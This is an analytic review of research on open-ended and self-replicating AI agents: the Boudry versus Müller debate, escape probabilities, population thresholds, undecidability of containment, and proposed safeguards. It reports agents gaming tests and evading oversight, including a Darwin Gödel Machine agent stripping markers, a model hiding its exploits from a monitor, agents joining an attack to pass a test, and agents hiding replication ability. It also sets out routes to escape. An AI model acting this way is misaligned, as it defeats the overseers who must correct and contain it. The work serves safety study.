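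*Evolvable AI* objects that farmers breed for traits such as the taste of milk, which don't affect whether they can control the cow, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may make a system harder to control. Boudry replies that people have selected chess programs for greater ability for decades without losing control of them. But a chess program can only output moves, however good it gets, while an agent that gets better at writing code can use that ability for other things.

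The standard equation that breeders use for selection on two traits helps to locate the disagreement. Applied to agents, it looks like this:

```
change in obedience per generation =
    (heritable variation in obedience) × (selection for obedience)
  + (link between obedience and ability) × (selection for ability)
```

The link between ability and obedience is negative if more capable agents tend to be less obedient. Suppose the link is −0.4, each trait has a heritable variance of 1, and developers select for ability with a strength of 1. If nobody selects for obedience, it falls by 0.4 units per generation. Developers can hold it steady by also selecting for obedience with a strength of 0.4, but ability then grows 16% more slowly.

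Müller and colleagues expect a negative link, while Boudry expects developers to select strongly for obedience, and both could be right. The changed agents in *SEABench* completed more tasks than their twins but behaved less safely. This hints at a negative link, but the researchers didn't breed from the changed agents. The equation also assumes that developers can select for obedience itself, but they may only be selecting for agents that look obedient in a test.

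Many people now select AI systems, not just the companies that build them. *Evolvable AI* argues that when anyone can download and modify a model, users may select models that are engaging or that evade filters, and that the result looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry compares this selection to medieval farming, in which thousands of people bred crops without a central plan. Such varied preferences should make AI less likely to converge on one selfish type.

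Boudry is right that these users are still breeders, as long as each new copy needs a person's decision. But dividing control among thousands of people makes containment harder. Nobody can recall every copy, and a single user who selects copies that evade removal could produce a version that causes trouble for everyone else. Boudry would attribute that harm to the user's intentions rather than to blind evolution. That may be fair, but it doesn't make the version easier to remove.

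### Tamed foxes and introduced toads

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, in their paper on the safety of open-ended AI, contrast tamed foxes with ecological interventions that failed. The best-known fox experiment began in the Soviet Union in 1959. The geneticist Dmitry Belyaev let only the tamest foxes breed, and within a few decades some of their descendants sought out human company. Belyaev was selecting for controllability itself, which is a counterexample to the claim that breeders change only traits unrelated to control.

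Cane toads are a notorious example of the opposite. People released them in Australia in 1935 to eat beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles, but they spread over a huge area and poisoned native predators that tried to eat them.

Belyaev's team kept the foxes in cages and chose every pair of parents. The toads chose their own mates and entered an ecosystem that nobody understood well enough to predict. The success with foxes is therefore a reason for optimism about AI that people breed under close control, but it is little evidence about AI that reproduces without permission.

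Domesticated animals and plants can also return to the wild, although domestication can leave them less able to thrive there, according to *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how organisms become feral. An escaped agent might be similarly handicapped at first, since it would need servers, electricity and money that people normally provide. The length of this handicap would depend on how quickly the agent or its copies learned to do without that help.

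### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed the *Brooms* essay into a PNAS commentary arguing that *Evolvable AI* overstates how close AI is to a dangerous form of Darwinian evolution. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) defended their warning in *Reply to Boudry*, and Boudry then answered them in *What Does AI Want?*

Müller and colleagues point out that people will have to judge increasingly complex AI by its behaviour, because they won't understand its inner workings. Behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry accepts this, but notes that people successfully bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

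The comparison with dogs has limits. An agent that passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 3 in 10,000, which would mean about 300 failures in a million similar tasks. Dog breeders also watched their animals for years in the places where the animals lived, whereas an AI test may be short and unlike normal use. A rare flaw in one dog affects only that dog and perhaps its puppies, but a flaw in a model is present in every copy.

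The sharpest disagreement is over deception. Müller and colleagues argue that deception, whether it evolved or came from training, gives AI systems leverage over people, which a system could use to gain the ability to replicate. Boudry replies that deception in biology means sending false information that benefits the sender's survival or reproduction. A moth with misleading wing patterns does not intend to deceive, but genes for more effective patterns leave more copies. A deployed language model gains no copies by misleading someone, so Boudry regards its behaviour as an imitation of deceptive people, like a chatbot's declaration of love.

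Distinguishing evolved deception from imitation could help to predict behaviour, because evolved deception should appear wherever it is advantageous, while imitation should depend more on context. The distinction makes little difference to a person who acts on the false information. Evolved deception can also arise under domestication, as it did when Avida organisms played dead in Ofria's test.

Boudry also argues that deception currently reduces a model's success, because companies train it out of the next version. But companies can only train out deception they notice, and penalising misbehaviour can make it harder to notice, as happened in Google's small training run.

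Boudry sees the two meanings of the word "goal" as the central issue in the wider debate. Evolved creatures have drives that persist across situations, including a deep impulse towards self-preservation, whereas AI systems have narrow targets that depend on the task and do nothing if nobody gives them one. Boudry therefore sees no reason to think that more intelligence would by itself make AI systems want to dominate.

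The July attack on Hugging Face partly supports this. Some agents put their own tasks at risk to help others, which doesn't look like a drive for self-preservation. Yet hundreds of them joined the attack just to pass a test. The lack of evolved drives is a reason to doubt that agents will seek power for its own sake, but it doesn't keep their behaviour within limits.

Ecoffet and colleagues add that a system's departure from the objective that shaped it can be a good thing. They give the example of humans, whom evolution selected for survival and reproduction. People nonetheless use contraception and devote their lives to art or mathematics, and few would want to give this up. An agent selected for making a profit might likewise depart from its objective by refusing to cheat a customer. The example is less comforting for developers, though, because they want something from the system and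 evolution wanted nothing from humans.

### Precaution and the evidence for urgency

The two sides also disagree about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They go further, arguing that when the range of expert opinion includes the collapse of society, people should respond to the worst outcomes in that range.

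Boudry replies that this counts the risks of a technology but not the harm done by giving it up. Opposition to nuclear power led to more deaths from air pollution, for example, and some countries suspended a Covid vaccine over blood clots although Covid caused far more of them. But Boudry mentions that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a persistent critic of the precautionary principle, makes an exception for truly catastrophic and irreversible risks.

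How much the choice of principle matters depends on the measure. A ban on releasing self-replicating agents would sacrifice little, since few legitimate uses seem to need them, and Boudry supports such a ban. Stopping all evolutionary search in AI laboratories would mean giving up systems such as AlphaEvolve, so the choice of principle could determine whether that measure is adopted.

Müller and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems copied themselves, including the contained test in which a model spread to new machines by hacking them, to show that the threat is near. They acknowledge that this copying is not yet a result of evolution, but argue that it makes a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible. The studies weaken the April paper's statement that known agents can't fully replicate. But they don't show that copies could keep finding machines to run on while defenders tried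 to remove them, or that differences between copies would affect which ones lasted.

*Evolvable AI* had also asked whether a "Wuhan moment" was approaching. Boudry objected that the virus behind Covid came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time, whereas people have bred AI throughout its history. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that the routes by which new animal diseases reach people were already known and that stricter rules could have constrained them. Boudry doubts that anyone had mapped all those routes, and expects the behaviour of escaped AI to be just as hard to foresee. He seems right, but that difficulty is a reason to prevent AI from escaping.

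### What both sides accept

Both sides think control over reproduction makes a fundamental difference. *Evolvable AI* treats the breeder scenario as less likely to end in catastrophe, and Boudry and Friederich warn that superintelligent AI reproducing without supervision could pose a grave danger to human societies. Boudry thinks self-replicating agents will plausibly get loose at some point, by accident or because someone releases them. In that case, Boudry accepts the comparison with antibiotics and expects that attempts to eradicate the agents would make the survivors harder to remove.

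They disagree more about what would follow. Boudry expects a long arms race, like the one against computer viruses, in which neither side wins permanently and obedient AI helps to hunt down the rest. Parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and decades of malicious software have not produced a true catastrophe.

Boudry and Friederich themselves class most computer viruses as only marginally Darwinian, because they reproduce without mutating. Decades of experience with them therefore can't show how an arms race with evolving programs would go. Parasites may also be a misleading comparison, because they need their hosts, unlike competitors for the same resources. Boudry mentions that early humans drove several large animals to extinction, but treats this as an exception and points out that escaped AI would have to compete with obedient AI. Obedient AI would be a defence only if it were capable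 enough and stayed obedient.

### Domestication and the digital record

Many exploits in digital evolution arose under breeder conditions, where experimenters controlled which candidates reproduced. Krcah chose the score for the jumping creatures, and GenProg's users chose its tests, but both got results they didn't want. So controlling which candidates reproduce doesn't guarantee that they will evolve as intended. In these cases, however, the candidates exploited the scores and tests, and none started reproducing outside the experimenters' control.

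The Darwin Gödel Machine shows the same gap in a system of AI agents. *Evolvable AI* describes it as moving closer to an ecosystem scenario. Boudry correctly replies that people set its benchmarks and that its agents never reproduced autonomously. But even though Zhang and colleagues fully controlled copying, the agent that removed their markers still ranked first.

Evidence from digital evolution also supports the claim that imperfect control selects for ways around it. Self-destruction evolved away in Askenazi's attack on Ray's planned reserve, and Ofria's organisms evaded deletion even under breeder conditions. In both cases, though, the programs survived without leaving the system that ran them.

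An exploit might still turn a breeder scenario into an ecosystem one. If developers rely on tests for whether an agent can copy itself without permission, an agent that hides this ability could pass and end up with internet access. Each step has a partial precedent, but no experiment has shown the whole sequence.

### What would favour each side

| Question | Evidence for Müller and colleagues | Evidence for Boudry |
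|---|---|---|
| Does selection for ability reduce obedience? | Obedience falls over many generations, even though developers also select for it | Obedience holds steady, including on checks that never influenced selection |
| Does imperfect removal breed resistance? | Agents that reproduce without permission get harder to remove, and their copies inherit the traits responsible | Defenders eliminate such agents, or the agents die out without people to maintain them |
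| Do many independent users still act as breeders? | Versions that evade removal spread although few users want them | Versions diverge according to what their users want |

Another laboratory test in which a model copies itself once would do little to settle the dispute, because it wouldn't involve inherited differences or selection. Another deceptive answer from a chatbot would fit both interpretations. Several years without trouble would not confirm Boudry's expectation of a manageable arms race unless agents had been reproducing without supervision then.

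Researchers could study the link between ability and obedience now by extending the arithmetic market. They could give each agent a rule that costs money to follow, reward obedience in some markets but not in others, and measure obedience separately in a way that never affects which agents get copied. To learn how agents respond to removal or to many independent users, researchers would also need records of which versions descended from which. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep such records for prompts, memories and tools as well as models.

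## What theory says about predicting and bounding open-ended systems

Records of descent describe what a population has already done, but safety depends on what it will do next. An open-ended system is by definition one that keeps surprising its observers. Whether anyone can still be sure of containing such a system depends on what the definition requires.

### The formal definition

Sheth and colleagues restate the definition of Hughes and colleagues with these symbols:

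| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A<sub>t</sub> | What the system produces at step t, such as a design, a program or an action |
| M<sub>t</sub> | The observer's predictive model after studying everything up to step t |
| L(M<sub>t</sub>, A<sub>u</sub>) | The loss, or how badly the model from step t predicts the product of step u |
| E[...] | The average over any randomness in the system and the observer |

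A system is open-ended for an observer if it meets two conditions:

```
novelty:       for every step t and every later step u,
               there is a still later step v with
               E[L(M_t, A_v)] > E[L(M_t, A_u)]

learnability:  for all steps t < u < v,
               E[L(M_u, A_v)] < E[L(M_t, A_v)]
```

Suppose an observer stops updating its model at step 100. The novelty condition guarantees that some product after step 101, say at step 140, is harder for this frozen model to predict than the product of step 101. By the same condition, some product after step 140 is harder still, and so on without end. A safety test that nobody updates is in the same position as the frozen model.

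This result is weaker than it may sound, because the condition only requires that a harder product always lies ahead. Most later products could still be routine. The average loss could also rise from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 and so on without ever reaching 2, so the frozen model would keep getting worse but never by much.

### Endless novelty without harm

A program can meet both conditions and still be harmless:

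```
start with a total of 0
repeat forever:
    flip a coin
    add 1 for heads, subtract 1 for tails
    print the total
```

After t flips, the best guess for any later total is the current total. If the loss is the squared error, the average loss for the total after v flips is v − t. The program only ever displays whole numbers, yet there is always novelty ahead because this loss grows with v, and watching for longer helps because the loss shrinks as t grows.

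Novelty therefore doesn't imply harm, so Sheth and colleagues have to add a separate function, h, for the harm each product does. They define a product's estimated risk as the average of h given what the observer knows. Safety certification fails if one product's estimated risk is within an acceptable limit but a later product's exceeds it. For the coin program, h is always zero, so certification never fails in this way. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that a similar condition for alignment with human values doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone. The trade-off they claim between speed, novelty and safety also needs further assumptions.

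Their formula for failed certification also leaves out the more worrying case, in which a product's risk looks acceptable at step t but turns out to be high. The formula calculates both risks from what the observer knows at step t, so it covers only dangers the observer could already foresee.

The coin program also shows how little the definition requires, since few people would call it creative. AlphaGo is a more impressive open-ended system with harmless products, since it only produces ways of playing Go. Drawing a boundary around harmless products is easy when they are this narrow, but much harder for an agent that writes text, because possible texts include malware and fraudulent emails.

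An open-ended system also doesn't have to explore everything it could. For example, Hughes and colleagues note that programs modelled on AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, lose to strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn. A system might therefore produce novelty forever without reaching a dangerous region, but nobody could count on this.

### Overseers who keep learning

Learnability helps oversight. After 1,000 flips, someone who stopped watching the coin program at the start will typically be wrong about the total by about 32, while someone who has seen every earlier total will be wrong by exactly 1.

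However, the condition guarantees only that an overseer does better with more history than with less, not that the overseer does well. A program that moves the total by 1 on the first flip, 2 on the second and so on still meets both conditions. But an overseer who has seen 999 flips will be wrong by 1,000 about the next total, and the errors keep growing however often the overseer updates.

People also have limited memories. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone reading Wikipedia articles in order of increasing complexity. At first, each article makes later ones easier to understand. Once the reader's memory is full, the reader starts to forget earlier articles, and someone who has forgotten what a derivative is will struggle with the chain rule. The sequence is then no longer learnable for that reader, though it might be for an AI system with a better memory. A system could therefore go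 on making discoveries after people had lost the ability to learn from them. Even a perfect learner can learn from a product only after the system has made it, which is too late if the product does irreversible damage.

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) argues, more pessimistically, that a society of agents can't be safe, closed and self-evolving all at once. It argues that information about safety constraints inevitably degrades in a closed system without outside correction. Similarly, general-knowledge answers decayed in Hintze's lineage of small models. But the argument applies only to closed systems. An overseer who intervenes, or a master copy of the rules that agents can't edit, would provide outside correction. The argument is therefore a reason to keep overseeing a population, but it doesn't show that overseen populations must become unsafe.

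### What no program can decide

Other arguments start from the theory of computation. In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly tell, for every possible program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. This is the halting problem. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply it to safety. They suppose that someone has written a checker that always determines correctly whether a program would harm people. They then give it this program:

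```
HaltHarm(T, I):
    run program T on input I
    harm people
```

Program T runs in isolation, so it can't harm anyone by itself. HaltHarm therefore harms people if and only if T stops. No checker can be right about every such program, because it would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend this result to superintelligence. They assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program, that its input can include any program's input, and that at least one of its possible operations harms people. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem in general.

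Alfonseca and colleagues define containment in an unusually demanding way. Their control strategy must stop the machine whenever there is reason to predict harm and let it run in every other case. Switching the machine off permanently wouldn't count, because that would also prevent harmless actions. The theorem rules out a perfect filter, but not a barrier that is sometimes too strict. The researchers also accept that approximate checkers are possible, with an error rate that could be very small but never zero.

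*Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence* (Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil, 2016) applies the theory of computation to evolution. It treats an evolving system as a deterministic program with unlimited possible states. Under the paper's definition, the system is adapted at a given step if a short program can compute a description of the environment from the system's state. For example, an organism is adapted if a short set of rules can turn its genetic code into the location of its food.

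They define *strong* open-ended evolution as a process whose complexity keeps reaching new heights without falling back much. Without the limit on falling back, a program that merely counted upwards could qualify. Their measures of complexity count only the structure in a state, not its randomness, so a long string of coin flips is not complex.

Their main theorem is that if a system keeps becoming adapted and shows strong open-ended evolution, no program can compute the list of steps at which it is adapted, or identify more than a finite number of them. In outline, if a 1,000-bit program could produce the list, each entry could be described by those 1,000 bits plus its position in the list. For infinitely many entries, the position is a number with no structure of its own, so the structure in those entries would stay close to 1,000 bits. Complexity would then keep falling back to that level,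 which the definition of strong open-ended evolution rules out.

This theorem is about when a system is adapted, not whether it does harm. It is also doubtful that any real system meets its conditions, partly because real computers have finite memories. The one example that Hernández-Orozco and colleagues give would have to solve the halting problem, so no computer could run it. If both the system and its environment were ordinary programs, someone could run them side by side, try every sufficiently short program on every state, and list the adapted steps as they found them. The theorem rules out such a list, so apparently no ordinary program in an ordinary simulated environment could meet the conditions.

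### Limits that don't need prediction

*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, accepts Alfonseca and colleagues' mathematics but points out that engineers don't have to judge every possible program. Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Similarly, a program that prints one sentence and stops is clearly safe. Developers can write programs in a form that makes it easier to prove how they will behave, and could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines.

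Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. They argue that formal verification, which means proving that a program has certain properties, works only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that machines meant to help with epidemics or poverty couldn't work under such restrictions. They have a point about today's agents, many of which are useful because they write and run new programs. But developers could let an agent write any program and run only those with a proof of safety. The checker would reject some safe programs, which is consistent with the theorem.

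Another option is to let the host machine or software enforce a limit. If the host stops every program after an hour, nobody has to determine whether a program would have stopped by itself. Tierra's virtual machine likewise confined its programs without Ray having to predict what they would do.

A host can enforce a limit only if it can recognise violations. It can detect a network connection or a copied file, but it can't reliably tell which of an agent's emails will seriously harm someone. The undecidability results are therefore more relevant to containing an agent's effects, which requires judging what an action will lead to, than to containing its code.

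Predicting a system and containing it are separate problems. The coin program is contained even though it is unpredictable, so a proof that nobody can predict a system does not prove that nobody can contain it. A simple computer worm that copies itself to every machine it can reach is predictable but not contained. Even if a barrier is possible, people may build it incorrectly. The evolved oscillator that worked as a radio receiver used a channel its designers had not thought of, and no theorem about prediction would have revealed that channel.

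### Gates on self-modification

Barriers around a system don't determine whether its changes are improvements. Systems that modify themselves usually have a gate for this, such as a test suite or a second model that accepts or rejects each proposed change. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and nothing else. Their proof constructs a candidate that works like this:

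```
work out whether the gate will accept this program
if it will: perform badly
if it won't: perform well
```

The gate is wrong whichever decision it makes. Even a randomized gate that is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time on each candidate is impossible. So is a gate that only has to find one improvement among the proposals whenever there is one.

A gate can still avoid accepting bad changes by being too cautious. Moser and colleagues show that both guarantees return if the gate runs each candidate for a fixed time and considers a limited number of proposals. But the guarantees then cover only the score measured in that time, and the researchers construct a series of changes in which this score rises at every step while true performance falls. The test scores of Ofria's organisms had already diverged in practice from their behaviour outside the test, and this did not require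 the organisms to compute the gate's decision.

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) examines what it takes to keep a system safe when it keeps changing indefinitely. If every step carries a 0.1% chance of letting an unsafe change through, the chance that none gets through is 37% over 1,000 steps and about 0.005% over 10,000. If the risk instead starts at 0.1% and halves at each step, the chance that none ever gets through is about 99.8%. For safety to last, the risks at all steps must add up to a finite total, so the check that screens changes has to get stricter over time.

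A stricter gate also rejects more good changes if safe and unsafe ones look similar. Scrivens calculates the results for a million steps whose risks may total no more than 1. The best possible classifier, which sorts changes by their measured features, would accept only about 87 safe changes, while a verifier that accepts only what it can prove safe could accept about 500,000. The classifier's figure assumes that the measurements for safe and unsafe changes form two bell curves one standard deviation apart. At two standard deviations, the same formula gives about 3,000.

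Scrivens's verifier accepts a change if the new settings are close enough to ones already known to be safe that the system's behaviour can't cross a defined safety boundary. On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, it accepted 35% of safe changes and no unsafe ones, though the safety guarantee relied on estimates of how sensitive the model was to change. A system that has to stay close to known settings also seems unlikely to remain open-ended for long.

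### The arithmetic of rare escapes

Suppose that each new variant in a population has a small chance, u, of escaping. The population produces N variants in each of G generations. Each variant stays inside with a chance of 1 − u, so if the variants are independent, they all stay inside with a chance of (1 − u)<sup>NG</sup>. The chance of at least one escape is therefore:

```
1 − (1 − u)^(N × G)
```

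When u is small, this is very close to 1 − e<sup>−uNG</sup>. If u is one in a billion, the results are:

| Total variants | Chance of at least one escape |
|---|---|
| 12 million | 1.2% |
| 100 million | 9.5% |
| 600 million | 45% |
| 1 billion | 63% |
| 10 billion | 99.995% |

In the main EQU experiment in Avida, each population tested about 12 million genomes on average, and all 50 together tested about 600 million. So a risk that is negligible for one population can become substantial across many. If each variant independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of escaping, a billion variants give one escape on average, but the chance of at least one is only 63%, because some runs would have several escapes and others none.

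Nobody knows u for a real barrier, and measuring it is hard. To be 95% confident that it is below one in a billion, testers would need about three billion independent trials without an escape. Ruling out an escape route by design, as Tierra's instruction set did, takes much less work than measuring a chance this small.

Adding barriers helps, but often less than people expect. Suppose a variant has a 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing each of two barriers. If it must cross both at once and the barriers are independent, its chance of escaping is 1 in 10 billion, so a billion variants have only about a 10% chance of producing an escape.

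The result is very different if a variant can cross the first barrier, survive and reproduce. About 100,000 variants are then enough for a 63% chance that one gets past the first barrier. If that variant leaves a million descendants, at least one will almost certainly cross the second. Rewards for simpler functions preserved intermediate steps towards EQU in a similar way. Multiplying the chances is therefore justified only if variants that cross the first barrier don't persist, for example because the host detects and deletes them. The barriers also need to be independent, because if both depend on the same faulty software, one exploit may be enough to cross both.

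The formula also assumes that every variant makes a separate attempt with the same chance of success. An agent that reasons can learn from a failed attempt, so u may rise during a run. Agents can also share what they find, as they did before the attack on Hugging Face. Suppose an escape requires three pieces of information, and each of 1,000 agents has a 1 in 100 chance of finding each piece. If they work alone, there is about a 0.1% chance that at least one of them finds all three, but if they pool their findings, the group is almost certain to have them all.

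Sharing also affects how many agents escape. If each of 1,000 agents works alone and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a hole, there is a 63% chance that at least one escapes, and the average number of escapes is one. If the first to find the hole tells all the others, the chance that any agent escapes is the same, but all 1,000 can escape.

Dependence can lower the risk too. A thousand copies of the same model may all try the same few ideas and fail for the same reason, so a thousand attempts could be little more likely to succeed than one. We can't tell whether the formula overestimates or underestimates the risk without knowing how similar the agents are and how much they communicate.

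### Population thresholds

An escape doesn't necessarily lead to a lasting population, since defenders may remove agents faster than the agents can add new ones. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, ask what happens if agents become better at acquiring computers when more of them work together. In their model, the whole population makes one joint attempt in each round:

```
average change in N per round = N × (κ × p(N) − μ)
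```

N is the number of active agents, and p(N) is the chance that their joint attempt succeeds. A success adds κ new agents for every existing one, and the population loses a share μ of its existing agents each round. The population grows if p(N) is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if p(N) is smaller.

If agents work separately, their chance of success doesn't depend on N, so neither does the direction of growth. For agents that collaborate, Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions, which a larger group can explore more deeply. This gives:

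```
p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref) × (N / N_ref)^(−β)
```

In this formula, p_ref is the chance of success measured in a test with N_ref agents, and β measures how much collaboration helps. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the population at which growth begins:

```
N_crit = N_ref × ((1 − p_ref) / (1 − μ/κ))^(1/β)
```

In the worked example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, growth requires 20%, and β is 0.035. Doubling the population reduces the chance of failure by only about 2.4%, but success still reaches 20% at about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see a population that could only shrink, even though 500 of the same agents could grow. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survive longer in groups.

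The threshold depends heavily on how collaboration works. If agents duplicate some of each other's work, it could rise to about 1,700. If a shared bottleneck limits how much a group can do, the threshold could be about 550, or every population could shrink, leaving no threshold. If large groups get in each other's way, only populations between about 760 and 2,600 grow.

Crawley and Tanaka also assume that each success adds new agents in proportion to the existing population, as if every agent could take advantage of it. If each success instead added a fixed number of agents regardless of population size, growth would stop once losses matched additions. They also assume that computers don't run out and that large populations are no easier to detect than small ones, although hundreds of agents attacking together might well attract more attention. The mix of agents stays the same as the population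 grows, so nothing in the model evolves.

The value of β is also uncertain. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to OpenAI's results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of writing working exploits. β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. In the worked example, those values would put the threshold between about 90 and about 1,800 agents. Each fit used only three data points, and the test measured whether agents could exploit known flaws, not whether they could add members to a population.

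The model therefore shows that safety in a small group doesn't guarantee safety in a large one, but it can't be used to predict the size at which a group becomes dangerous. Crawley and Tanaka do not claim that any current population is near a threshold. Public data on how well groups of agents perform at cyberattacks cover groups of at most 16 agents, far fewer than in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort.

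## Proposed safeguards and the evidence for them

A laboratory that finds its agents safe in groups of 16 still needs a way to keep larger groups safe. Researchers have proposed safeguards for open-ended and evolving AI, but most are suggestions for research and have been little tested. Ecoffet and colleagues wrote in 2020 that they could offer few confident recommendations because so little work existed on the problem.

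### Avoiding forbidden regions

One of their questions is whether a search can find what people want without ever trying anything catastrophic. They suggest studying this with MAP-Elites, a search method that divides possible results into niches and keeps the best result it finds in each. The experimenters would list some niches to fill with good solutions and others that must stay empty, then try to meet both goals by choosing which existing results have offspring. In a simpler version, the search would collect as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall.

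A search of this kind normally runs a candidate to find out which niche it belongs to. To avoid running forbidden candidates, it has to predict which ones they are. Suppose 1% of new candidates are forbidden, and a predictor catches 99% of those but also wrongly blocks 20% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 candidates, the search would still run 10 forbidden ones and would block 19,800 harmless ones. The blocked candidates would probably include many of the most unusual harmless ones, because the predictor's training data would contain few like them. If the search breeds from the candidates that the predictor allows, it may also select for ones that the predictor misclassifies, as happened with Ofria's isolated test.

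The EQU experiments in Avida partly test whether incentives can steer evolving populations. Withholding the reward for one or two simpler functions did not reliably prevent populations from evolving EQU, but withholding it for all of the simpler functions did. But EQU itself always earned a reward, so populations might be easier to steer away from a niche that earns nothing.

### A more accurate second test

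Ecoffet and colleagues also suggest evolving agents in a simulator that needs little computing power and then testing them in a more accurate one, which stands in for the real world. Their example is POET, a program that evolves obstacle courses along with agents to cross them. The second simulator could have slightly different physical constants or a more realistic physics engine. This safeguard sacrifices little novelty, because it mostly rejects agents that depended on faults in the first simulator.

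Cheney's vibrating robots would probably have failed such a test if the second simulator had used shorter time steps. But a second simulator can't expose an exploit that relies on something neither simulator models, such as the radio signals that one evolved circuit picked up. It also stops being informative if its results decide which candidates reproduce, because it then becomes part of the score. In mathematics, Georgiev and colleagues similarly paired a fast, "leaky" checker with a slower, exact one.

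Tests of AI agents might be more accurate if they were longer and the agent's surroundings changed while it worked. In *OpenART Arena*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 10,513 such scenarios, which need a median of 97 tool calls to complete. The medians for six earlier safety tests ranged from 1 to 15. In each scenario, the task and the safety rules stayed fixed while an automated attacker changed things the agent could see, such as its files, tools or stored notes.

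The attacker's success rate was 85% overall and ranged from 38% to 100% across the 75 combinations of agent software and model. Because the attacker learned from each attempt, these rates don't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use. In the failed runs, the first unsafe output came a median of 37 actions after the agent first read the altered material, and in three quarters of cases the gap was at least 20 actions. A test that ended fewer than 20 actions after that first reading would have missed most of these failures. In some runs, the agent checked for a risk early on but did not repeat the check when equivalent content appeared later in a place it trusted.

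In simple scenarios, altering the surroundings gave the attacker an advantage of only about 2 to 3 percentage points over rewriting the instructions alone, but in the most complex ones the advantage was more than 17 points. The agent software also accounted for about a quarter of the variation in results, so a model passing a safety test doesn't establish that every agent built on it is safe. These results show that fixed tests miss problems that arise when the environment changes. Chen and colleagues did not let the agents reproduce, and a changing population could add further problems.

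### People as breeders

People could also choose which candidates reproduce, or step in when one causes trouble. Ecoffet and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment in which human choices made a search for novelty more efficient, and they propose studying whether such choices also make the results safer. Belyaev's fox breeding is a reason to think they could, at least when people select for a trait they can see.

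Time is one obstacle to having people judge every candidate. A person who took ten seconds over each one would need more than 11 years of eight-hour days to judge the 12 million genomes that a typical Avida population tested. A program trained to predict people's preferences could make most of the choices, but its predictions would then be the fitness function, and the search could exploit the program's mistakes.

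Human selection can also reduce novelty, because people may reject a correct result that looks wrong. Hodjat's team at first mistook a correct solution for a bug. People choosing quickly among thousands of candidates would probably have discarded it.

### Limits on exploration and complexity

Sheth and colleagues propose letting a system explore only within a set distance of behaviour already known to be safe. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, and it works if people know how quickly harm can rise as behaviour changes. Suppose the highest acceptable harm score is 10, a tested behaviour scores 4, and the score can rise by at most 2 per unit of change. Everything within 3 units of that behaviour is then safe to try. If a behaviour at the edge also scores 4, the safe region extends by another 3 units, but if it scores 9, the region extends by only half a unit.

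A search like this slows down near danger and can't jump across a dangerous region to reach a safe one, so it may never find some of the best discoveries. It also needs a reliable measure of distance, which is hard to define for language. For example, deleting "not" from an instruction is a tiny edit that can reverse what an agent does. Sheth and colleagues suggest that language models could judge novelty and risk in such cases, but those judges would make mistakes that the search might exploit. Scrivens's verifier for GPT-2, a small test of the general approach, let no unsafe changes through but rejected most of the safe ones.

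They also propose a budget for complexity or novelty, which would limit how much each product can differ from the one before. This would slow change enough for overseers to keep up, but it wouldn't limit the total change. A system allowed to change 1% of its code at each step could replace all of it in 100 steps. Measuring every step from a fixed starting point would prevent this, but would also stop the system from ever changing much.

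The size of a change is also a poor guide to its importance. The edit that gave one Darwin Gödel Machine agent a perfect score was small, and a single mutation enabled Avida organisms to perform EQU. A complexity budget is therefore most useful for keeping products simple enough for people to inspect. People would still have to find the important changes through that inspection.

### Oversight that adapts

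Since a fixed test falls behind a system that keeps changing, Sheth and colleagues suggest overseers that evolve alongside it. Monitors that use little compute could screen everything and pass suspicious cases to more capable overseers, which would learn from each new kind of product. Some overseers might be open-ended themselves. In principle, this preserves more novelty than a fixed boundary, because the overseer can learn to accept unfamiliar products that turn out to be harmless.

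The overseer then needs oversight too. If developers keep the versions that raise the fewest false alarms, they may select for overseers that raise few alarms at all, including warranted ones. If they also train the system on the overseer's verdicts, it may learn to satisfy the overseer instead of behaving well, much as the model in Google's small training run stopped mentioning its exploits. Detecting either problem would again require checks that aren't used for training or selection.

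Sheth and colleagues present all of these as research directions and say that open-ended AI still needs safety benchmarks. So far, the evidence comes mainly from fixed monitors, such as the one in *SEABench* that often missed harm caused by a faulty tool.

### Speed, novelty and safety

According to Sheth and colleagues, every open-ended system faces a trade-off between how fast it produces things, how novel those things are and how safe the system is. Their weaker version of this claim is that nobody can maximise all three at once, which would be unsurprising, because few systems have one setting that is best for three different purposes. Their stronger version is that improving any two *necessarily* makes the third worse. They call this trade-off structural but do not derive it from their definition of open-endedness.

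The conclusion can't follow from that definition alone, since running the harmless coin-flip program twice as fast would not make it dangerous. Fixing the faults in a badly built system could also make it faster, more creative and safer at the same time.

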